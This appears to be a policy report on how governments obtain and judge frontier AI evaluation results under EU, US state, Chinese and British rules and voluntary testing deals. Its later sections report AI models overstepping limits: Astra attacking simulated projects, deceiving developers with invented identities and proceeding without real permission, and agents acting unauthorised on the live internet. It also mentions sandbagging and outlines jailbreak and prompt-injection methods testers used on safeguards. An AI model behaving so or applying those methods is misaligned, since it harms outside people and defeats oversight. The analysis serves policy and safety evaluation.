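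Most of this research concerns how models behave, for example whether they deceive. For capability evaluations, the more direct worry is that a model will deliberately underperform on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Published experiments have demonstrated that language models can do this, but they don't show that any model has done it in a test before release. A single score can't settle the question, because a model that holds back can get the same score as one that lacks the ability.

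Officials can still look for unusual patterns in the results. A model that matches its rivals at ordinary chemistry but falls far behind them on the dangerous part is worth investigating, although a developer who removed hazardous material from the training data would produce the same pattern. Test results have misled regulators before. Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel vehicles, so regulators' measurements were accurate for the test but misleading about emissions on the road. McCaslin and colleagues cite the case as a reason for wanting detailed reports from AI developers.

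### When a high score overstates the danger

An evaluation that misses a model's ability gives false reassurance, but a result can also raise a false alarm. The best evidence comes from biology, because researchers there have measured the same kind of help from AI models both on a computer and in a laboratory.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks (2026)* reports that novices with access to AI models reached over 17 percent accuracy on computer-based biology tasks, compared with about 5 percent for novices who had only the internet. The study gives the gain as 4.16 times, but that is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself was a little less than 3.5 times as high. Nearly 90 percent of participants reported no meaningful barrier from the models' safeguards, according to Scale AI. How much a model appears to help depends on what the comparison group has. The only test without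 a clear gain was one where the researchers had given both groups the key scientific paper.

Results in the laboratory were different. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, to work on tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. The assessors did not know who had used AI. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2 percent), against 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

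The models got some technical details wrong, and many participants struggled to get usable answers. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A high benchmark score can overstate what a novice would achieve, and one reason is that a written answer cannot give them hands-on skill.

The models may still have made a difference. Only nine people finished in total, so even a real doubling of the success rate would more likely than not have gone undetected. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results across all the tasks after the trial, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further in 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked. The trial rules out a very large effect on novices from the models of mid-2025, but a moderate effect is still possible. It does not show what effect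 the much stronger models of late 2026 would have on novices or trained biologists.

Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 fits between these two studies because it graded written plans, which are closer to the real task than multiple-choice answers but much further from it than laboratory work.

Average scores can also mislead. In a comment on NIST's draft guidance for benchmarks, researchers at Princeton University argued that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient, because benchmark scores can differ from what happens when people use AI agents in practice. If a model fails unpredictably, its average score can overstate its usefulness to a business that needs consistent results and understate its usefulness to a hacker who can try again after a failure.

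Uplift trials are the natural remedy. NIST's draft on them, SP 2400-801, is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Researchers disagree even about the word "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label because it implies an improvement that the evidence may not show, and because it means different things to safety researchers and to those who study work performance.

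There is also disagreement about what such trials are for. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) tested a protocol with volunteers, then dropped formal hypothesis tests and recommended detailed descriptions of how people used the model, on the grounds that regulators did not yet need a single yes-or-no answer. That reasoning is persuasive for small trials, where a significance test is likely to find nothing, but less so where a threshold decides whether a developer must add safeguards, because someone then has to say yes or no. A good report would give officials both the description and the range of effects consistent with the data.

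### What officials need to be told

STREAM, a standard that McCaslin and colleagues drew up with advice from 23 experts, lists what developers should publish about chemical and biological benchmarks. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups: relevance to a threat, construction and grading of the test, elicitation, the model's performance, the baseline, and interpretation. Many cover basic details, such as the number of questions, the exact model version, the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty. They are needed because developers often omit such details. When OpenAI tested its o3 model with a published biology benchmark, for example, it replaced multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones. That made the test harder and more realistic, but a reader unaware of the change would misjudge the score.

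The less obvious criteria matter most to someone deciding whether to act. Developers should say which results would count as evidence for or against a dangerous ability, and whether they decided this before the test. They should state how long their staff had to interpret the results before launch and report notable disagreements among them. They should also predict how performance might change in the near future, which helps a government that needs months to prepare.

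STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could meet every criterion while describing a bad test. The checklist also has no separate item for leaked questions or for signs that the model recognised the test, and a government reader should ask about both. Where publishing a detail could help criminals, McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving it to an independent body, such as a government security institute, and including that body's statement in the public report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers already share many details with such institutes. Officials are therefore better informed than the public, but they still depend on the developer's account unless someone checks it.

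Governments are working on common practices for the tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment until the end of March 2026, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* describes a list of key practices and open questions published by an international network of government evaluators. The network has ten members, including the United States, Britain and the European Union.

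A usable report of the invented result at the start might read as follows, again with invented figures: "We tested the version we plan to release, with its refusals removed, on 40 unpublished tasks, making 100 attempts at each. The model solved 10 tasks at least once, and 4 of them on most attempts. Professional testers with a day per task solved 18. We set the threshold at 15 before testing, because a model at that level could replace a junior member of an attack team. In 6 percent of attempts the model's reasoning mentioned a test. Two of our seven reviewers think the threshold is too high." The score is still 10 out of 40, but an official can now ask why two of the company's reviewers disagree with the threshold.

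## Legal duties to report results

Officials can insist on a report as full as the invented one only where a law entitles them to it. The European Union comes closest, with a Code of Practice that calls for almost everything in the invented report, but officials may receive the results on launch day or up to three weeks later. American state laws require summaries at release. China requires test results before a chatbot opens to the public, but its tests concern what the model will say more than what it could help someone do. The United States had the only Western rule that required developers to report dangerous-capability results before release, and it no longer applies.

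### Which models the EU rules cover

The AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in American state laws. The duties apply to any developer that offers such a model in the EU, which can include Chinese companies that have no testing agreement with Britain or the United States. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that the act's exemptions for open-source models do not extend to those with systemic risk, so publishing a model's weights does not remove these duties.

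The developer of such a model must evaluate it, look for ways to misuse it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the dangers the Commission is concerned about, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The act also requires developers to keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, and to give it to the AI Office on request. The act itself sets no deadline for submitting results before a launch.

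According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the Act's threshold for powerful models, or after the developer learns that it will. Companies plan the size of a training run in advance, so this notice can come months before release, but it doesn't describe what the model can do.

### What the Model Report contains

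The voluntary Code of Practice sets out steps with deadlines for meeting the EU AI Act's general duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it. xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits the developer of a model with systemic risk to send the AI Office a Model Report. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to the model's risks, and describe the tasks, scoring, elicitation and any human scores used for comparison. It must also compare the model's risks with safeguards in place to its risks when fully elicited.

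For each evaluation, the developer attaches at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Officials can use these to check for problems such as refusals or a faulty tool. If a faulty tool spoils 5 percent of attempts, five random samples have only a 23 percent chance of including a spoiled one, so the office's right to request more samples is more useful than the five-sample minimum.

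The report must also explain why the company considers the remaining risks acceptable, what safety margin it allowed, and which foreseeable developments would undermine its judgement. Companies set their own thresholds, which the Code calls risk tiers, but these must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. These requirements go beyond what companies had promised voluntarily. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve safety policies they examined scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk the company would tolerate.

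Companies still partly decide how much they have to justify. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that a developer can meet the Code's requirements while disclosing little, because the Code does not settle what counts as relevant or as an adequate justification. In one example, OpenAI counted GPT-6 Astra's refusal of a task in a capability test as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This errs on the side of overestimating danger, and a company that counted refusals as failures would report a lower score for the same behaviour. The paper proposes that the AI Office publish its own list of the points where developers make such choices, so that officials can compare companies. The Astra example is weak support for this, since the Code already requires a description of the scoring. The argument is stronger where a company must justify its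 threshold, because the Code does not say what counts as a sufficient reason.

### When the results arrive

Signatories commit to writing the Model Report before they put a model on the market, but they need only give the AI Office access to it "by the time" the model goes on the market. They may take up to 15 business days longer if the office considers them to be acting in good faith and they send an interim report without delay. The interim report must cover the company's reasons for going ahead and any changes in the wider risk landscape, but it need not include the evaluation results. A company that launched a model on Monday 5 October 2026 could therefore have given officials its conclusion that day and the evidence as late as Monday 26 October. That delay is longer than the 13 days between the partner and public releases of GPT-5.6.

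Each signatory must have a Safety and Security Framework that sets out its risk tiers and the safeguards each tier would trigger. The company must confirm the framework at least two weeks before launch and give the AI Office unredacted access to it within five business days of doing so, so officials should have it about a week before launch at the latest. The framework must also estimate when the company expects to build a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. A government preparing for a new cyber ability might learn more from that forecast than from a score on launch day, although the forecast may be wrong and need only give a range of dates.

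According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, the act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* treats some internal use as bringing a model under the act, for example when the model is essential to a service the company provides to others. A developer that uses an unreleased model only for its own AI research has a better claim to fall outside the act. The Code goes further on paper by committing signatories to assess risks throughout a model's life and to stop development if the risks are unacceptable, but it does not schedule a full report on a model that never reaches the market.

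Similar rules apply to later changes to a model. The developer must finish an updated report before it releases a deliberate change that affects the risk assessment, and then has five business days to share it. For its most capable models, it must send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions.

Developers send the EU's AI Office their Model Reports without redactions, except those that national security laws require. If the US government classified a model's cyber evaluation results, an American developer could lawfully leave them out of its report, though they would probably be the results the AI Office most wanted to see.

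### The AI Office's powers since August 2026

Developers had a year to adjust before the Commission's power to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now order a developer to reduce a risk or even withdraw a model (Christoph 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Commission guidelines, companies that have not signed the Code will get more requests for information and have to answer in more detail.

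The EU AI Office's power to evaluate a model is stronger than anything the British or American testing institutes have, but it is slow to use. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the office must first consult a board of member states. It can then evaluate a model only if the documents it has obtained are insufficient to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the AI Act's scientific panel. It can request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and must state its reasons and a deadline. A process that begins with inadequate paperwork is unlikely to produce a test result before a launch. The unit that would do the testing had 36 staff when the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

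The AI Office began demanding information within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The Mondaq article describes two sets of requests. One, sent to developers, covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office. In October the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026).

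These requests are some of the best evidence on compliance so far, though a request does not establish a breach, as Arab48 notes. Still, a company that received the second kind had apparently not met the clear duty to publish a summary a year after that duty took effect. The duty concerns copyright, so missing it is little evidence of how well the leading developers report dangerous abilities. Outsiders cannot check the Model Reports, because the act's confidentiality rules cover what companies send under the Code, and the public sees at most a summary.

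The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents. A developer has two days to report that its model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The July 2026 hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models was the first prominent case. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post. However, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to a report that OpenAI notified the EU under the act. Both could be true if the notice came after the blog post or Benifei did not know of it. Neither account shows whether OpenAI met the five-day deadline.

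### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), in force since January 2026, requires AI developers to give some information to the public and some to a state office. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a transparency report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as that report. Releasing a model to partners triggers the reporting duty, but giving evaluators access to test it does not.

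Separately, the company must give the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months. This duty does not depend on a launch, so the state could learn about an unreleased model, though the summary may arrive long after staff began using it.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the emergency office, in most cases within 15 days. A theft of weights or a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and other harm must generally be on the scale of 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also qualify. In California, a developer would not have to report an intrusion into another company's servers that met none of these conditions, but the European Code would give the developer five days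 to report it.

California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company subject to the main duties. A company can also be fined for breaking its own framework, so the framework's wording matters. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model with high cyber ability. OpenAI disputed this, arguing that the safeguards were required only for models that also had long-range autonomy. Stelling and colleagues had already observed that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The penalty gives companies a reason to promise less and to word their promises vaguely, since vague promises are harder to break.

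SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and the federal government. A federal testing agreement with secrecy terms could limit what California learns, but the law's other requirements would still apply.

New York's RAISE Act follows much the same pattern and takes effect in January 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists the main differences: developers have 72 hours to report an incident, repeat violations can bring penalties of up to $3 million, and large developers must keep the state informed of who owns them. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul agreed on a version closer to California's before signing it.

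Illinois has the same 72-hour deadline and $3 million ceiling. From 2028, large developers must also undergo an annual independent audit of their compliance, according to Tam's November 2026 overview of American rules. The audit mostly verifies whether a company did what its framework and the law required. The state does not license the auditors. A yearly audit can reveal that a company skipped its own tests, but the company may have released several models by the time the auditor reports. Tam adds that Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers, and that no federal bill on frontier models has passed.

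### South Korea, China and Britain

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of models that are trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations and meet additional government criteria must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, and must have a system for handling accidents. They must submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The act does not link this submission to a model's release or require any particular capability test. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

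China requires companies to provide test results before release. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service able to influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials also test the models with their own questions. The procedure is formally a filing, but it amounts to approval because a service cannot lawfully open without it. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed it. The regulator can order a service that breaks the rules to suspend operation.

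The assessment follows instructions that a national standards committee issued in February 2024, which became the basis of a national standard in 2025. The 2024 version lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and answers too unreliable for specialised uses such as medicine. The first group includes inciting subversion, damaging the country's image and promoting terrorism or obscenity. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks and puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, which must answer 90 percent of those acceptably.

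In two further tests, the model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions it should not answer and no more than 5 percent of a sample it should answer. The second sample includes questions on Chinese history, culture and politics, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss sensitive subjects. The company also checks a sample of its training data for illegal or harmful material.

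The Chinese tests measure what a model says to an ordinary user with its safeguards on, not the most it can do without them. A model could pass them all and still be capable of expert-level hacking. Under the 2024 instructions, developers should pay attention to longer-term dangers, including self-replication and help with malware or biological weapons, but the instructions include no test for them. Chinese officials therefore have strong power to hold back a release but little evidence about these dangers to base that decision on.

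Britain has no law that requires developers to report capability results or give UK AISI access. The Labour Party's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the makers of the most powerful models, but the institute still relies on voluntary agreements. The Online Safety Act requires some services, which can include chatbots, to assess risks before significant changes, but those assessments cover the risks to users from illegal and harmful content. Martino Lena describes a case in which Anthropic did not give UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before release, which no British statute required it to do.

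### The American reporting rule of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report to the government if they were developing, or intended to develop, a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights and how those holders protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model or look for dangerous behaviour. The threshold was 10<sup>23</sup> operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

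Until NIST issued guidance on testing, the order required companies to report any results on whether a model could make biological weapons easier to obtain, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself. The duty was ongoing, so companies could not wait until release to report. It covered only tests that companies had run, and did not itself require them to run more.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence and collect information about it. Wilfully refusing to supply such information is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. Critics objected that a law meant for securing military supplies was a poor basis for permanent oversight of software. In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the act to compel reports, including safety-test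 results. The Commerce Department proposed quarterly reporting that September but had not adopted it when President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. The government never published the companies' reports, so outsiders cannot judge how useful they were. Executive Order 14409 later returned to the subject, but it invited companies to take part instead of requiring them to.

### Before release or after it

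| Law | What officials receive | When | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code | Notice of the model; framework; full evaluation results | Notice and framework before release; results by launch or up to 15 business days later | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Summaries of internal-use risk; the public report | Usually quarterly; public report by release | $1 million per violation |
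| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar to California; ownership filings | Similar to California | $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois (audits from 2028) | Incident reports; developers undergo a compliance audit | Incidents within 72 hours; audits yearly | $3 million for repeat violations |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Results of risk management | No link to release | 30 million won |
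| China's generative AI rules | Results of content and refusal tests | Before public launch | Suspension of the service, among others |
| US Executive Order 14110 (rescinded) | Training plans; red-team results | Continuing, including before release | $10,000 or a year in prison |

A small change to the Code could get results to the AI Office before release. Signatories must already complete a full risk assessment before launch, so most of the evidence exists by then. If the Model Report were due on the same day as the framework, two weeks before launch, the AI Office would have time to read it and ask questions. Companies that keep training and testing until the last few days would have to settle on a final version earlier, or report on a near-final one and explain what had changed. Two weeks would still be too short for the office to run a serious evaluation of its own, unless the developer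 had already given it access.

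## Voluntary testing by the British and American governments

The British and American testing institutes often get the early access that the EU's AI Office would need, though no law requires developers to grant it. A company gives the institute access to a model before launch, the institute tests it and reports its findings to the company, and the company decides what to do. The company can also leave an institute out, as Anthropic did with UK AISI in September 2026.

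### The American agreements

The US institute signed its first agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic, under which it was to receive each company's major new models before and after public release. According to Tech Monitor, it also intended to work with its British counterpart on safety feedback to the two companies. The two institutes had agreed that April to test models jointly and share access to them, and before the end of the year they published joint evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of o1. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements with the companies did not provide for public transparency or include every frontier developer.

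The institute kept testing models after President Trump returned to office in 2025, though observers had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI development. On 5 May 2026, by then called CAISI, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the older agreements to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and the president's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quoted a spokesperson who called the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships "ongoing" under updated memoranda of understanding, which usually record intentions without binding the parties. Meta, one of the seven companies that promised the White House external testing in 2023, was not among the five companies with agreements.

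The agreements allow CAISI to test models before and after release, often in reduced-safeguard versions, and to do related research. They also support testing in classified environments, where officials can compare a model's output with attack methods that the government keeps secret. Specialists from other agencies can join the evaluations and comment on them through the TRAINS Taskforce. NIST lists the aims as sharing information, encouraging voluntary product improvements, and giving the government a clear view of AI capabilities and international competition, so CAISI has purposes beyond safety. NIST reports more than 40 completed evaluations but does not separate tests before release from later ones.

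### How UK AISI gets and tests models

UK AISI began testing models before release in the winter of 2023–24, a few months after its founding. The testing depends on the companies' consent, and some of them have signed partnership agreements. Google DeepMind expanded its partnership with a new research memorandum in December 2025. Microsoft announced a partnership on 5 May 2026, the same day as its American agreement, covering dangerous capabilities, safeguards and society's resilience to AI. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives the purposes of its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as helping governments understand the risks of AI and helping the companies secure their systems.

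In 2024 the institute tested models' cyber, chemical and biological abilities, their ability to act as agents, and the strength of their safeguards. It has since added tests of whether a model can copy itself to other machines, underperform on purpose, or sabotage safety research. Models' success rate on its self-replication tests rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its testers have found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system they have tested, but doing so has become harder. For some kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to break one model as to break another released six months earlier.

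The institute also tests models after release, including open-weight models from companies that have no agreement with it. In 2026 it found that the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If the gap holds, officials who learn of a new cyber ability before a closed model's release have roughly half a year to prepare before anyone can download a model that matches it.

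Governments can sometimes test a Chinese model before its weights are published. Moonshot AI opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test by the two institutes between those dates. Kimi K3 performed worse on cyber tasks than the leading closed American models. The institutes could not have stopped the release, but they could tell their governments what to expect.

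### Safeguard tests in 2025

Two of the best-documented cases concern safeguards rather than capabilities. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of its constitutional classifiers, filters that detect and block jailbreaks. It also supplied models with protection ranging from none to full, so testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to get past increasingly strong defences.

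Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that government testers could get past its classifiers with a false note claiming that a human had already reviewed the exchange. They also hid harmful requests in ciphers, split dangerous text into harmless-looking pieces, and built a universal jailbreak, which works across many different requests. Anthropic patched the false-note weakness. In response to the universal jailbreak, it redesigned its safeguards to remove the whole class of weakness instead of blocking only that attack. The company does not give success rates for the attacks. Testers found weaknesses both before and after deployment, but Anthropic does not say which came when, so outsiders cannot tell how much it fixed before release.

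According to OpenAI, UK AISI began in May 2025 to attack the safeguards meant to stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to make biological weapons. OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. Until then, the teams met about once a week. The testers attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testers attacked it again. The institute produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to engineering fixes, some to changes in how OpenAI enforced its rules, and some to further training of its classifiers. One set of flaws let malicious content enter or leave the product without triggering moderation.

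OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that by the end of testing, testers needed sophisticated methods to find a universal attack and set off many warnings, so OpenAI's monitoring would probably have caught and banned a real attacker. This is good evidence that government testers can improve a product before launch. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had published the attackers' success rate at the start and end of testing.

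CAISI also had early access to ChatGPT Agent, but it found the agent's two most serious flaws only after the release. The testers first thought that nobody could exploit the flaws, but then combined them with hidden instructions that hijacked the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

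### Capability and behaviour tests in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73 percent of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. A harder test, The Last Ones, simulates a company network that an attacker must take over in 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that this would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

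Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, so the result shows that the model can do the task but gives little information about how reliably. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), and the model was still making progress as it neared that limit. But the test was easier than a real attack because the network had no active defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks after gaining access to them. It does not say whether its tests came before the announcement, and it reports no resulting change to the model. It addressed its advice to organisations with networks to protect.

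After an accident in its own testing, UK AISI wanted its test of GPT-6 Astra to show what the model would do without permission. On 28 July 2026, while comparing two simulated networks, the institute ran seven models through 122 attempts at a hacking exercise. In 10 of the attempts, an AI agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. Most of those actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the rest from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute published an account in August and later described changes to its security. Government testing of dangerous models with their safeguards off can cause the kind of harm it is meant to prevent.

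The Astra test recreated such a situation, with other language models simulating every tool and outside system. Astra received difficult hacking exercises that earlier attempts had failed to solve, in an environment where someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra attacked simulated open-source software projects outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 percent. It wrote malicious code, invented identities to deceive the projects' developers, and made honest contributions first to win their trust. When UK AISI rewrote the instructions to rule out the internet more explicitly, Astra still attacked such projects in 2 of 500 runs.

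Astra often asked for permission first (81 percent), but it sometimes went ahead (27 percent) after receiving only an automated reply, and in some of those cases its reasoning had identified the reply as automated. The main doubt about the test is that Astra often considered whether it was in a simulation. If it misbehaves only when it correctly concludes that nothing is real, the results are much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. However, models from other companies have taken forbidden actions in real environments after wrongly deciding that parts of them were fake, so correct reasoning in a test is only limited reassurance.

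Based on its own tests, OpenAI had described Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that Astra kept more closely to its instructions and limits. But in UK AISI's fuller results, published on 28 September, Astra completed a supply-chain attack (an attack through software that others rely on) in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The 29 percent and the earlier 12 percent must come from different runs or different ways of counting, so the increase does not mean that the model got worse. OpenAI and UK AISI could also both be right, because they tested different situations. An official who had read only OpenAI's results, though, would have expected the new model to be safer in this respect too.

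On 3 September, OpenAI released Astra and published UK AISI's first findings in the system card, while the institute was still running follow-up experiments. The release included new monitoring that can pause a conversation when an agent seems to exceed its instructions. OpenAI says the monitoring came from its experience using Astra internally, and its account of the British test in the card mentions no change made in response.

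The institute's hardest network, Zero Energy, went unsolved for even less time than The Last Ones. The institute spent five months building it, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, with a median time of about 15 hours and a median cost of $168, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. That result implies, with 95 percent confidence, a success rate of at least about 78 percent under the test's conditions. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

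A setup error made the test easier than the institute had intended by starting the models further inside the network, though without login credentials, as Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The test therefore measured what a model can do after someone has got in, and the institute plans a version that also starts from outside. It published these results in December, when GPT-6.2 Astra was already on sale, so the public, at least, learned about this ability after the launch.

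### Executive Order 14409

In May 2026 the Commerce Department described CAISI as the industry's main contact in government for testing commercial AI. Four weeks later, Executive Order 14409 created a separate arrangement for cyber abilities and gave the main decision to the NSA, an intelligence agency. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency, lead the work. The Commerce Department, to which CAISI belongs, is only consulted. The White House's text of the order sets out four steps:

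1. The agencies develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and choose the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They can share their assessments with developers and researchers as appropriate.
2. A developer can approach the government while a model is still in development to find out whether it is covered. The NSA's director decides, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and others.
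3. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. Rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats and intellectual property apply to this access.
4. The government and the developer together choose the trusted partners who get the model early, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

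The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offers three days of access still follows the order. They come before the release to partners. If the partners then had the model for two weeks, officials could first get access up to 44 days before the public launch, though the order doesn't entitle them to use the model during the last 14 days. The scheme covers only cyber abilities, so it would not cover a model that could help a novice make a biological virus but was mediocre at hacking. The government would have to rely on the CAISI agreements to test that model.

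The order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing and preclearance applies only to this part. Another provision leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, and the Commerce Department used such powers when it restricted Anthropic's models in June. A developer can therefore decline to take part without violating the order, but the government could still restrict its model.

The Congressional Research Service sees three ways in which the voluntary scheme could miss a dangerous model: a major developer might decline, the secret criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short. The order also provides no new money, so it is unclear what resources the agencies have for the benchmark. If the scheme collects sensitive details of the most capable models, the federal systems that hold them become a more attractive target for spies and criminals.

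The agencies had until 1 August to design the framework. A White House official said they had met the deadline and were discussing next steps (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The tests assess whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, and companies choose whether to take part. The administration does not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders know little about how long a typical review lasts, which companies have joined, or how the NSA and CAISI divide the testing.

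### The request that American testers go first

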